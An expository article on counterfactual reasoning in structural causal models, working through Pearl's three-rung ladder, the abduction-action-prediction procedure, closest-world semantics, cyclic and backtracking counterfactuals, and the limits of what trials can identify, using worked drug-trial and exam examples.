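# Counterfactuals in structural causal models: what the equations add at the top of Pearl's causal ladder

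## Structural equations and the three rungs of the causal ladder

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how each quantity in a system gets its value from the quantities that cause it. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these models to predict the effects of changes such as a new tax or drug. The same equations also apply to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if something in the past had been different. A civil court faces such a question when it has to decide whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl points out in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*.

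Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Counterfactuals are on the top rung. They are hard to answer because nobody observes the alternative. A patient who took a drug on Monday, for example, cannot also have gone without it on Monday. A structural causal model still gives an answer, but how reliable that answer is depends on where the equations came from.

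### The parts of a model

Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, works with a small example about a pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. That makes five variables and five equations. The equation for the pavement is

Wet = (Rain or Sprinkler or A) and not B

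Here A stands for anything else that could wet the pavement, such as a broken water pipe, and B for anything that would keep it dry despite the water, such as a plastic sheet. A and B are background factors, which are inputs that the model does not explain. Papers also call them exogenous variables, disturbances or noise terms, and usually write them as U. The equation itself involves no chance, so all the uncertainty comes from the background factors.

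A structural equation has a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. Moving a term across the equals sign is valid algebra, but it changes the equation's causal meaning. In Pearl's example from economics, one equation describes how consumers choose the quantity they buy at a given price, and another describes how manufacturers set the price. An economist who writes both with quantity on the left can still solve them, but can no longer tell which one a government price control would override.

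A model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. The graph shows which variables affect which, but omits the functional form, which is how an equation combines its inputs (by adding them, say, or by the "or" and "not" of the pavement example).

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Turning the sprinkler on by hand, written do(Sprinkler = On), replaces the sprinkler's equation with Sprinkler = On and keeps the other four. A passer-by who finds the sprinkler running has some evidence that the season is dry and that it has not rained, but the person who turned it on has learned nothing about the season by doing so. This method assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism that people can change without disturbing the others, which is sometimes false. For example, consumers who expect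 shortages under a price control start hoarding, so the demand equation changes too. Pearl's remedy is to add equations for their expectations.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal definition. A structural causal model is a tuple of four parts, (U, V, F, P(U)):

- U is the set of background factors, which get their values from outside the model.
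- V is the set of modelled variables V_1, ..., V_n, also called endogenous, which get their values inside it.
- F is a set of functions, one structural equation for each modelled variable, of the form v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i). Here pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of V_i (its "parents" in the graph) and u_i for the background factors that enter its equation.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background factors.

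Each setting u of the background factors represents one unit, an individual case such as a patient, and P(U) describes how common each kind of unit is in the population. If the equations contain no loops, u determines the actual value of every modelled variable and the value it would have had under any intervention. Replacing the equation for X with the constant x, keeping u the same, and solving for Y gives Y_x(u), the potential outcome of unit u under X = x.

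Definitions of a structural causal model differ on whether the background factors of different variables must be independent of one another. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) assumes that they are. Bareinboim and colleagues call models with independent factors Markovian and also allow models in which a single hidden factor, such as a patient's general frailty, can enter several equations.

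Structural equations predate the causal ladder. In 1943, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what a coefficient in a system of simultaneous equations could mean, given that it generally differs from the regression slope in the data. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo with the answer that each equation describes a hypothetical experiment, and with the first procedure for deriving a policy's effect from a model. To represent a government that holds national income at a fixed level, Haavelmo added an adjustable spending term to the income equation and left the other equations alone. Strotz and Wold simplified this in 1960 by deleting the income equation altogether. Pearl turned that step into the do-operator, built a theory of counterfactuals on it in *Causality* (2000), and introduced the ladder to general readers in *The Book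 of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie. Not all economists accept the later part of this lineage. Heckman and Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, also trace the definition of causal parameters to Haavelmo's hypothetical models, but they see limits to what Pearl's graphical calculus can do for economic models.

### Seeing, doing, imagining

The bottom rung covers what can be learned from passive observation. Its typical expression is P(y | x), the probability that Y = y given the observation X = x. Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a shop manager who wants to know how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy dental floss. Sales records are enough to estimate this, but not to predict what happens to floss sales if the manager doubles the price of toothpaste, because past high prices may have come from a shortage that raised prices in every other shop too. That second question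 belongs to the middle rung, where the typical expression is P(y | do(x)), the probability that Y = y if someone sets X to x from outside.

A dice game in Bareinboim and colleagues shows how observing differs from intervening. Two dice fall out of sight, and the players learn only X, their sum, and Y, the first die minus the second. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. The intervention do(X = 2) makes the person who reports the sum announce 2 whatever the dice show. This doesn't affect the dice, so the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

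The top rung contains expressions of the form P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example that shows how this rung differs from the one below. Someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. The player calls heads and loses. Heads and tails are equally good calls before the flip, so at the middle rung, the effect of the call is zero. But given that the player called heads and lost, the coin must have come up tails, and calling tails would have won $10,000.

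Questions about interventions usually concern the future and counterfactual questions the past, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* observes. Tense is only a rough guide to a question's rung, though, and so is the notation. P(Y_x = y) on its own means the same as P(y | do(x)), which an experiment can estimate. An expression is on the top rung when it joins events from different worlds in one probability. In P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), the facts x′ and y′ belong to the actual world and Y_x to an altered one, but all three concern the same unit. An experiment never shows the same unit in both worlds, since it gives each treatment to different people.

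Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and observational ones. Without the known facts, a counterfactual question becomes a question about an intervention, and if the intervention is also removed, it becomes a question about observation. The reverse does not hold, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that complete knowledge of a lower rung almost never determines everything on a higher one.

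### One drug and three survival rates

The same paper contains an invented medical example in which a single model gives three very different figures for survival with a drug. Everything about the case is known.

A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. Hypertension occurs only in resistant people, 95% of whom have it. Doctors, who cannot see the resistance, tend to go by the hypertension: 90% of the time they prescribe the drug to patients who have it and withhold it from patients who don't, and 10% of the time they do the opposite. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the rest. In the equations, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this becomes:

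- Hypertension: Z = 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, otherwise 0.
- Drug: X = 1 if Z and U_x are equal, otherwise 0.
- Survival with the drug (X = 1): Y = 1 if U_r = 1, otherwise 0.
- Survival without it (X = 0): Y = 1 if U_r and U_y are equal, otherwise 0.

The last two lines are one structural equation, split to make it easier to read. U_r represents resistance. The four background factors are independent. U_r equals 1 with probability 0.25, U_z with probability 0.95, U_x with probability 0.9 and U_y with probability 0.7.

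On the first rung, observation, 29% of the population takes the drug and 21.5% takes it and survives, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215/0.29, or about 0.74. Among people who don't take it, the survival rate is only 0.32. Someone with only hospital records would conclude that the drug saves lives.

Suppose a health official gives the drug to everybody. This replaces the equation for X with X = 1, and survival drops to P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, survival is 0.40, so on average the drug lowers survival.

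The remaining question is whether the drug would have saved the people who went without it and died. They make up 48.3% of the population, and those among them who would have lived with the drug make up 1.05% of the population, so P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.0105/0.483, or about 0.02. The other 98% or so would have died even with the drug.

The three figures differ because each is the share of resistant people in a different group. In this model, patients survive with the drug exactly when they are resistant. Resistant people are common among the patients whom doctors choose to treat and make up a quarter of the whole population. They are very rare among people who had no drug and died, since most resistant people either got the drug or survived without it.

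Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors were choosing well, noting that about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on the drug. Overall survival supports this conclusion, since 44% of the population survives under the doctors' practice, more than would if everyone or no one were treated. These calculations were possible only because the structural equations were already known. They acknowledge that such equations may be available in parts of physics, chemistry or molecular biology, but that nobody has them in most practical settings, particularly those involving people.

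### Storing probabilities or storing functions

Much causal analysis makes do with a weaker object, the causal Bayesian network. It has the same kind of graph, but in place of a function each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Interventions are easy to handle. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, and to set a variable from outside one strikes out its factor and keeps the others. For the pavement, with the sprinkler forced on, that gives

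P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet)

A causal Bayes network includes no background factors, and questions on the two lower rungs don't require them. In 2012 a wetlands researcher asked whether people should stop building causal models as networks. Pearl (2012) replied in *On Structural Equations versus Causal Bayes Networks* that, except for counterfactuals, the difference between networks and structural equations was "so minute that it is not worth the dissuasion". According to Pearl, a modeller who likes to ask what factors determine a variable will end up with structural equations, while one who prefers to ask whether wiggling one variable changes the probability of another will end up with a network.

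The pavement example shows why. Suppose a plastic sheet covers the pavement on 5% of days, and ignore broken pipes. The network then gives a 0.95 probability of wet pavement when it rains, whether the sprinkler is on or off. One day it rains, the sprinkler is off, and the pavement is dry. Would it have been wet had the sprinkler been on too? The closest the network has to an answer is its 0.95 entry for rain with the sprinkler on. With the structural equation, the probability is zero, because the pavement could only have stayed dry in the rain if the sheet was there, and the sheet would still have been there with the sprinkler on. This answer depends on inferring something about that day from what happened and keeping it fixed in the imagined version of the same day. The structural equation makes this possible by including the sheet as a background factor, which the probability table averages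 over.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, makes the same point with a made-up dose trial. One patient received a dose of 4 and had a final health score of 5. The graph and the trial data show that raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves scores by about 1.9 points on average, but they don't determine what that patient's score would have been at a dose of 6.

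*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) concludes that structural causal models are sufficient but not necessary for counterfactuals. It treats a structural causal model as a Bayesian network with extra structure, in which each variable depends deterministically on its parents and a hidden noise variable. The dispute over whether structural equations are necessary is partly about what to call the model. Under any name, the model needs some component that stays the same between the actual case and the imagined one, and a network containing only the observed variables lacks it.

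### Alice and the trial

From here on we use a simpler example, a large randomised trial of a drug in which a coin flip decides who gets treated. Of the treated patients 70% recover, and of the untreated patients 40%. Let X = 1 mean treatment and Y = 1 mean recovery. Because the coin flip is independent of patients' prospects, seeing and doing give the same recovery rates in this trial. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) are both 0.7, and the corresponding probabilities without treatment are both 0.4. These rates are identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for each. The drug raises recovery by 30 percentage points on average.

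Alice was one of the treated patients, and she recovered. Would she have recovered without the treatment?

In symbols, the answer to the question is P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), where Y_0 is a patient's outcome without the drug and Y_1 the outcome with it. One minus this number is the probability of necessity, the chance that Alice would not have recovered without the drug, given that she took it and recovered. Her recovery on the drug may be evidence about how she would have fared without it, so the answer may differ from 40%, the recovery rate among untreated patients. That rate describes patients in general, including those whom the drug would not have helped.

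Alice's recovery narrows down her response type, which is the pattern of outcomes a patient would have under each treatment. With two treatments and two outcomes, there are four types: recovers either way, recovers only if treated, recovers only if untreated, and never recovers. Wang and colleagues use the term consistency for the assumption that a patient's observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment actually received. Alice was treated and recovered, so consistency gives Y_1 = 1, and she must be one of the first two types. Nobody in the trial was observed both with and without the drug, so no patient's record can distinguish those two types.

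The trial supplies two recovery rates. A structural causal model of the trial has two equations, X = U_X for the coin flip and Y = f_Y(X, U_Y) for recovery, with U_X and U_Y independent. Together, f_Y and the distribution of U_Y determine a numerical answer to Alice's question.

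## Posing a counterfactual question and computing its answer

### Which rung a question is on

Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject the nearly identical "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) traces the difference to what the listener holds fixed. With "didn't", the listener treats Oswald's innocence as new evidence and Kennedy's death as a fact, so somebody else must have killed him. Drawing this conclusion from evidence is a task for the bottom rung. The sentence with "hadn't" is a counterfactual, in which the listener reruns history without Oswald's shot and leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

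We can place a question on the ladder by writing it in notation and checking each probability or average separately. The question belongs on the top rung if any one of them joins outcomes of the same unit under incompatible treatments.

In the $10,000 coin bet from Wang and colleagues, let G be the player's guess and W the winnings. Before the flip, the average winnings E[W_heads] and E[W_tails] are both $5,000. Each average involves only one guess, so comparing them stays on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. A player who guessed heads and lost may ask what they would have won by guessing tails. This quantity, E[W_tails | G = heads, W = 0], combines the loss under one guess with the winnings under the other.

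Two kinds of expression look counterfactual, but a trial can estimate them. The average effect E[Y_1 − Y_0] contains both treatments, but it equals E[Y_1] − E[Y_0], and a trial can estimate those two averages on different people. The share of patients who recover only if treated, P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0), cannot be separated into two averages in this way. A trial can also estimate an expression that conditions on a fact about the patient, if the treatment could not have affected that fact. For example, the recovery rate among untreated sixty-year-olds in the trial estimates P(Y_0 = 1 | age 60). Conditioning on Alice's recovery is different, because the drug may have caused it.

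The "if" part of the question has to specify a definite change. An intervention sets a variable to a value, so a structural causal model has no ready answer to "had the dose not been 4" when there were several other doses. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe Bob, who runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. "If Bob had stayed and typed something" doesn't specify what he types, and whether the bomb explodes depends on that. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a standard example of an ill-defined treatment. A person could have been thinner through diet, surgery or illness, and these may affect the heart differently. "Had Alice not been treated" is definite because the trial had only one alternative to the drug.

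### A top-rung question that a trial can answer

Suppose we leave out Alice's recovery and ask how likely the treated patients in general would have been to recover without the drug, P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1). This question is on the top rung because it combines the treatment they received with an outcome under the opposite treatment, but we can still answer it from the trial. A coin flip assigned treatment regardless of anyone's prospects, so without the drug the treated group would have recovered at the same rate as the untreated group, 40%. Their actual rate was 70%, so the effect of treatment on the treated is 30 percentage points.

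In ordinary practice the treated may differ from everyone else, but data can sometimes still show how they would have fared without treatment. In the invented hospital of Bareinboim and colleagues, where doctors chose whom to treat, 40% of the population would survive if the drug were banned. In the hospital's records, 22.7% of the population went without the drug and survived, and a ban would change nothing for them. The rest of the 40%, or 17.3% of the population, must be people who took the drug and would have survived without it. Since 29% took the drug, their survival rate without it would have been 0.173/0.29, or about 60%. With the drug it was 74%. So the drug raised survival by about 14 points among the people who took it, although it lowers survival on average.

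That calculation needed only the records, the result of a ban and the assumption that a ban does not change untreated people's outcomes. It used no structural equation. According to Pearl, records alone are enough whenever a researcher can find the treatment's ordinary effect by adjusting for measured variables.

Alice's question adds the fact that she recovered on the drug. No trial record links that fact to her outcome without the drug, so the link has to come from the equations.

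### Abduction, action, prediction

If a unit's background factors u are known, the definition of Y_x(u) gives the answer directly. In *On the First Law of Causal Inference* (2014), Pearl calls this definition a law because everything else about counterfactuals follows from it. Assigning a probability to each setting u of the background factors determines the probability of every statement about potential outcomes, including statements that combine them with observed facts.

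For a real person nobody knows u, only some evidence e about what happened. Pearl's procedure then has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence to update the distribution of the background factors from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the changed equations with the updated background factors.

The probability P(Y_x = y | e) is the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which the changed equations give Y = y.

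Consider a student who gets some tutoring (X), does some homework (H) and sits an exam (Y). All three are on a scale where 0 is the average student. Suppose the equations are

X = U_X

H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

and that the student has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would her exam score have been if she had done twice as much homework, H = 2?

Abduction solves the equations for her U terms. Her tutoring gives U_X = 0.5. Tutoring accounts for 0.25 of her homework, so U_H = 0.75. Tutoring and homework together account for 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75 of her score, which leaves U_Y = 0.75. The action step replaces the homework equation with H = 2. Prediction then gives Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

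Her tutoring stays at 0.5, because an intervention on homework doesn't affect what came before it. Her U_H no longer matters, because the intervention removed the equation that used it. Only U_Y carries information about her from the actual exam to the imagined one. Without it, the predicted score for a student with the same tutoring who is made to do the same homework would be 1.15, assuming that U_Y averages zero. Her U_Y adds 0.75, which represents whatever made her do better than expected from her tutoring and homework.

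In Alice's case abduction leaves some uncertainty. Suppose that U_Y measures how severe a patient's illness is, and that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let untreated patients recover if their severity is below 0.4, and treated patients if it is below 0.7:

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.4 + 0.3X, otherwise 0

This equation reproduces the trial's recovery rates of 40% and 70%. Alice was treated and recovered, so her severity was below 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely. The action step sets X = 0. She would then have recovered only if her severity was below 0.4, which has a probability of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. Under this equation, the probability of necessity is the remaining 43%.

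The same equation gives a definite answer for a treated patient who did not recover. That patient's severity was at least 0.7, so the patient could not have recovered without the drug either.

### Where the functional form enters

The action step requires knowing only which equation to replace, but the functional form of the equations matters in abduction and prediction. In abduction, it determines what we can infer about U from an observation. The exam equation adds U_Y to the other terms, so each score corresponds to exactly one value of U_Y. With the severity threshold, a recovery is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.7.

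In prediction, the functional form determines what the same U does under the other treatment. Suppose that U_Y, instead of adding a fixed amount to the score, measures how much a student gets out of each unit of homework:

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + H × U_Y

Since the student did one unit of homework, abduction again gives U_Y = 0.75. But with two units, U_Y now contributes 1.5, so the predicted score is 2.65 instead of 1.90. The causal graph is unchanged, and the average effect of homework is still 0.4 per unit if U_Y averages zero.

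An experimenter could tell these two exam equations apart, because scores would spread out more at higher levels of homework if U_Y multiplies it. No experiment can separate some other pairs of equations, and some of those pairs give different answers for Alice. Linear equations avoid much of this difficulty. With them, Pearl notes, experiments that can estimate the average effect of a treatment can also estimate the average counterfactual outcome for people with given evidence. For Alice, that means adding 0.4 to her actual score, an answer that depends on the assumption that the equations are linear.

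### "Would have" and the nearest possible world

Before Pearl, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed a button to launch a nuclear attack, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

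Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. Avoiding large violations of natural law comes first, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit needs an extra small miracle and brings only rough resemblance to the actual world, so the world with the war counts as more similar. A structural causal model gives the same answer more simply. Pressing the button replaces the equation for the button and leaves the equations from the button to the missiles unchanged.

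Even after this revision, Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of a different case. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won if you had bet. This keeps the result of the flip fixed, although such particular facts should matter little on Lewis's ranking. If the equation is Win = Bet × Heads and the bet does not affect the coin, you change Bet to 1 and leave Heads at 1, so Win equals 1.

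A blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, shows how much a counterfactual's answer depends on the equation. Suppose that the person flipping the coin does so gently with the left hand if you bet, and vigorously with the right hand if you don't. It is then far from clear that you would have won, because betting would have led to a different flip. The model needs an arrow from the bet to the coin. Pearl prefers mechanisms to similarity because people can describe them compactly and compute with them, but the modeller still has to know which mechanisms there are. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can explain what a structural equation means without relying on counterfactuals.

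How far do the two theories agree on the logic of "would have"? In 1998 David Galles and Pearl proposed axioms for structural counterfactuals. The main ones, for a unit u, are:

- **Composition.** If setting X to x makes W equal w, then also forcing W to be w changes nothing else. In symbols, if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u).
- **Effectiveness.** A variable that someone sets to x has the value x: X_xw(u) = x.
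- **Reversibility.** Suppose that, with X set to x, forcing W to be w makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to be y makes W equal w. Then Y already equals y when only X is set to x.

If Alice was in fact treated, forcing her to be treated changes nothing. This is the consistency assumption, a special case of composition, so it follows from the equations and doesn't have to be assumed separately. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) points out that the full system also needs axioms of definiteness and uniqueness, which together ensure that every variable has exactly one value under every intervention.

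Galles and Pearl concluded that loop-free models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found their argument faulty but showed that a version of their conclusion holds. Loop-free models correspond exactly to a subclass of closest-world structures, at least for questions whose "if" part sets particular variables to particular values. One can turn any such model into an ordering of worlds that gives the same answers, and any ordering in the subclass into equations.

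The correspondence fails for some models with loops. Halpern constructed one with three variables that are all initially off. Turning on A turns on B but not C, turning on B turns on C but not A, and turning on C turns on A but not B. The equations have a single solution under every intervention, but no ordering of worlds can reproduce them. Suppose A is on in the closest world where at least one of the three is on. That world is then also the closest one with A on, so B is on and C is off. But because B is on, it is also the closest world with B on, which requires C to be on. Starting with B or C leads to the same contradiction. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that such equations describe, so this result matters more for the logic than for practice.

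More importantly, the equations settle every counterfactual about the modelled variables for each unit, because a function returns only one value. Stalnaker's theory also settles every counterfactual, because it assumes a single closest world. Lewis rejected that assumption and allowed ties. Suppose a fair coin is never flipped, and a world where it lands heads is as close as a world where it lands tails. On Lewis's account, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if flipped, and also false that it would have landed tails. In a structural causal model, one of the two is true, and the 50% probability reflects ignorance about the background factors.

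Alice's 57% has the same meaning. Under the severity equation, she either would or would not have recovered without the drug, and the probability describes our uncertainty about which, given the evidence. A follower of Lewis could object that there may be no fact about Alice that determines the answer. Representing that possibility requires equations with chance built into them.

### Equations that run in a circle

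Definite answers also depend on the equations having exactly one solution. Equations without loops always do, because the variables can be computed one at a time in causal order. Equations with feedback, as when price and quantity depend on each other, may not. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*: the equations A = B and B = A have infinitely many solutions, while A = B + 1 and B = A have none.

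They also warn that a model with a unique solution can lose it after an intervention. For instance, suppose A = B × C + 1, B = A and C = 0. The only solution is A = B = 1. Setting C to 1 turns the equation for A into A = B + 1, which contradicts B = A. The model therefore can't be used to compute what would have happened if C had been 1, even though it describes the actual world.

When the equations have several solutions or none, Halpern counts a counterfactual as true if it holds in every solution. If there are several, this works like Lewis's treatment of ties between equally close worlds. If there are none, every counterfactual is true, including both "Y would have been 0" and "Y would have been 1", so anyone using the rule should first check that a solution exists. Halpern's earlier *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* makes the uniqueness of solutions a separate axiom, which a modeller can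 drop.

Some models with loops still have well-defined interventions and counterfactuals, as models without loops do. These include the "simple" models that Bongers and colleagues define, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution given the other variables. The pair A = 0.5B + U_A and B = 0.5A + U_B is one example. A modeller can also remove a loop by adding time. For example, today's price might depend on yesterday's quantity, and today's quantity on today's price. The modeller then has to say when the imagined change happens.

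### Asking what would have been different earlier

An intervention changes nothing upstream, and this sometimes gives an odd answer. The same blog post repeats an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, there would surely have been no inquiry into their mysterious disappearance. But a model that includes the cars' earlier arrival on the road predicts an inquiry, because setting "cars on the road" to zero leaves their arrival in place. In the model, the cars arrive and then disappear without explanation. People who imagine an empty road usually imagine that the cars never drove onto it.

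This way of thinking is called backtracking. It keeps the equations intact and changes the background factors to bring about the imagined fact. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives it a general formal definition. Backtracking is difficult because there are usually many ways to change the past. For the student to have done two units of homework, 0.5X + U_H has to equal 2. If she had the same tutoring but was more diligent, then U_H = 1.75 and her score would again be 1.90. If extra tutoring explains the whole difference, then X = 2.5 and her score rises to 3.30, because tutoring also helps her directly in the exam.

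To choose among these pasts, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a rule that gives each alternative setting of the background factors a probability, given the actual setting. One option is a bell curve centred on the actual values, which favours small changes. If tutoring and diligence are equally free to vary, the student's tutoring averages 0.9 and her score 2.18 under this rule. A different rule gives a different score, and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that observational data do not generally determine which rule is right. A question may also have no answer under this approach. If Y always equals X, no change in the background factors can make them differ, whereas an intervention can override the equation for Y.

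Backtracking counterfactuals also cannot distinguish between some causal models. Suppose two variables always have the same value, either because X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third factor sets both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that under any given rule, all three models have the same backtracking counterfactuals. Someone who wants to know whether X makes a difference to Y therefore needs the interventional reading. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where the question is what must have gone differently for a machine to be working now. People seem to switch between the two readings in roughly this way. In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event than when asked about its effects, and most did not backtrack when asked about effects.

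For Alice, the two readings can agree. The coin flip is the only cause of her treatment, and it affects her recovery only through that treatment. If the coin had landed the other way and her illness had been just as severe, she would have gone untreated, and her chance of recovery would again be 57%.

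## Why experiments do not settle the equations

The severity equation that gave 57% for Alice is one of many that fit the trial. Others give different answers, and a larger trial would not rule them out.

### Two models of one trial

Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, imagines a very large randomised trial in which half the patients die, whether treated or not. Let X = 1 mean treatment and Y = 1 survival, and let U_X and U be two independent fair coins. The coin U_X decides who gets treated, so X = U_X. Pearl then writes two different equations for survival:

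- No-effect model: Y = U.
- Reversal model: Y = U if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U if X = 0.

The treatment changes nobody's outcome in the no-effect model and everybody's in the reversal model:

| Patients | No-effect model, untreated | No-effect model, treated | Reversal model, untreated | Reversal model, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 (half) | survive | survive | die | survive |
| U = 0 (half) | die | die | survive | die |

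Each column contains one group that survives and one that dies, so survival is 50% in both arms under both models. In the trial records, each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the patients under both models. Intervening on survival doesn't distinguish the models either, because survival has no effect on the coin that assigned the treatment. The two models therefore agree on every observational and experimental probability.

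A patient who was treated and died must have U = 0 in both models. Without treatment, this patient's probability of survival would have been 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the reversal model. An experiment gives the proportions in each column of the table, but finding how treatment affected this patient requires comparing two entries in the same row.

Asking about groups instead of individuals doesn't help. Pearl points out that the percentage of treated patients who died but would have survived untreated is just as hard to find, since none of those patients went untreated.

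Researchers can get some evidence by later treating the survivors from the untreated group, but only if each patient keeps the same U, so that their response stays the same over time. These survivors would all live if the no-effect model were true and all die if the reversal model were true. Pearl notes that in this 50/50 trial, the percentage who die on later treatment equals the percentage of treated patients who died but would have survived untreated. If each patient instead gets a new random value of U on the second occasion, half of them will die under either model.

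### Response types as background factors

Every patient in Alice's trial has one of the four response types, however complicated the biology. In the severity equation, U_Y can take infinitely many values, but they produce only three of the four types. Patients with severity below 0.4 recover with or without treatment, those between 0.4 and 0.7 recover only if treated, and the rest don't recover either way.

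We can therefore write the model more simply by letting the background factor be the response type itself. Each type is a function from treatment to outcome, as Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, sets out:

| Response type | Function | Outcome untreated | Outcome treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Y = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovers only if treated | Y = X | 0 | 1 |
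| Recovers only if untreated | Y = 1 − X | 1 | 0 |
| Never recovers | Y = 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model in this form is called a canonical model. Its equation for Y applies the patient's function to the treatment the patient gets. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) proves that if the observed variables have finitely many values, every structural causal model has a canonical counterpart with the same graph and the same counterfactual probabilities, even when the original background factors are continuous. A search through the canonical models therefore covers every possible answer.

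*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) counts 2 × 4 = 8 combinations of treatment and response type for one two-valued cause and one two-valued effect. The probabilities of these eight combinations determine every probability on all three rungs. The number of response types grows quickly with the number of two-valued causes, from 4 with one cause to 16 with two and 256 with three. A response type such as "recovers only if treated" also describes how a patient would respond but not why.

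### What Alice's trial leaves open

Let a be the share of patients who recover either way, b the share who recover only if treated, h the share who recover only if untreated, and n the share who never recover. The trial and the rules of probability give three equations:

a + b = 0.7 (treated patients who recover)

a + h = 0.4 (untreated patients who recover)

a + b + h + n = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b − h = 0.3. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* calls b the treatment benefit rate and h the treatment harm rate. The trial fixes the difference between them but neither one separately, because there are four unknowns and only three equations. The harm rate can be as low as 0. It can't exceed 0.3, because n = 0.3 − h and a share can't be negative. So the share of patients who benefit can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and each value gives a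 different model with the same trial results. Three of these models are:

| | No harm | Unrelated outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way (a) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Recovers only if treated (b) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Recovers only if untreated (h) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Never recovers (n) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Chance that Alice would have recovered untreated (a/0.7) | 57% | 40% | 14% |

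The "no harm" column uses the severity equation. In the "unrelated outcomes" column, each patient has two independent background factors, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. A treated patient recovers if the first is below 0.7, and an untreated patient recovers if the second is below 0.4. Alice's recovery on the drug is then no evidence about whether she would have recovered without it, so her chance of recovering without it is the ordinary untreated rate of 0.4. The "most harm" column uses a single factor, U_Y. Treated patients recover if it is below 0.7, and untreated patients recover if it is 0.6 or more, so most patients who recover on the drug would not recover without it.

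All three models predict that 30 more people in every 100 will recover if everyone gets the drug, so a health service that wants to know that number can use any of them. But Alice's answer depends on which model is right. Enrolling more patients would make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise, but it would not provide the missing fourth equation.

### Pairing two sets of outcomes

If 40 of 100 patients would recover without a drug and 70 would recover with it, a trial can show those two totals. A structural causal model also determines which patients would recover in both cases, in only one, or in neither.

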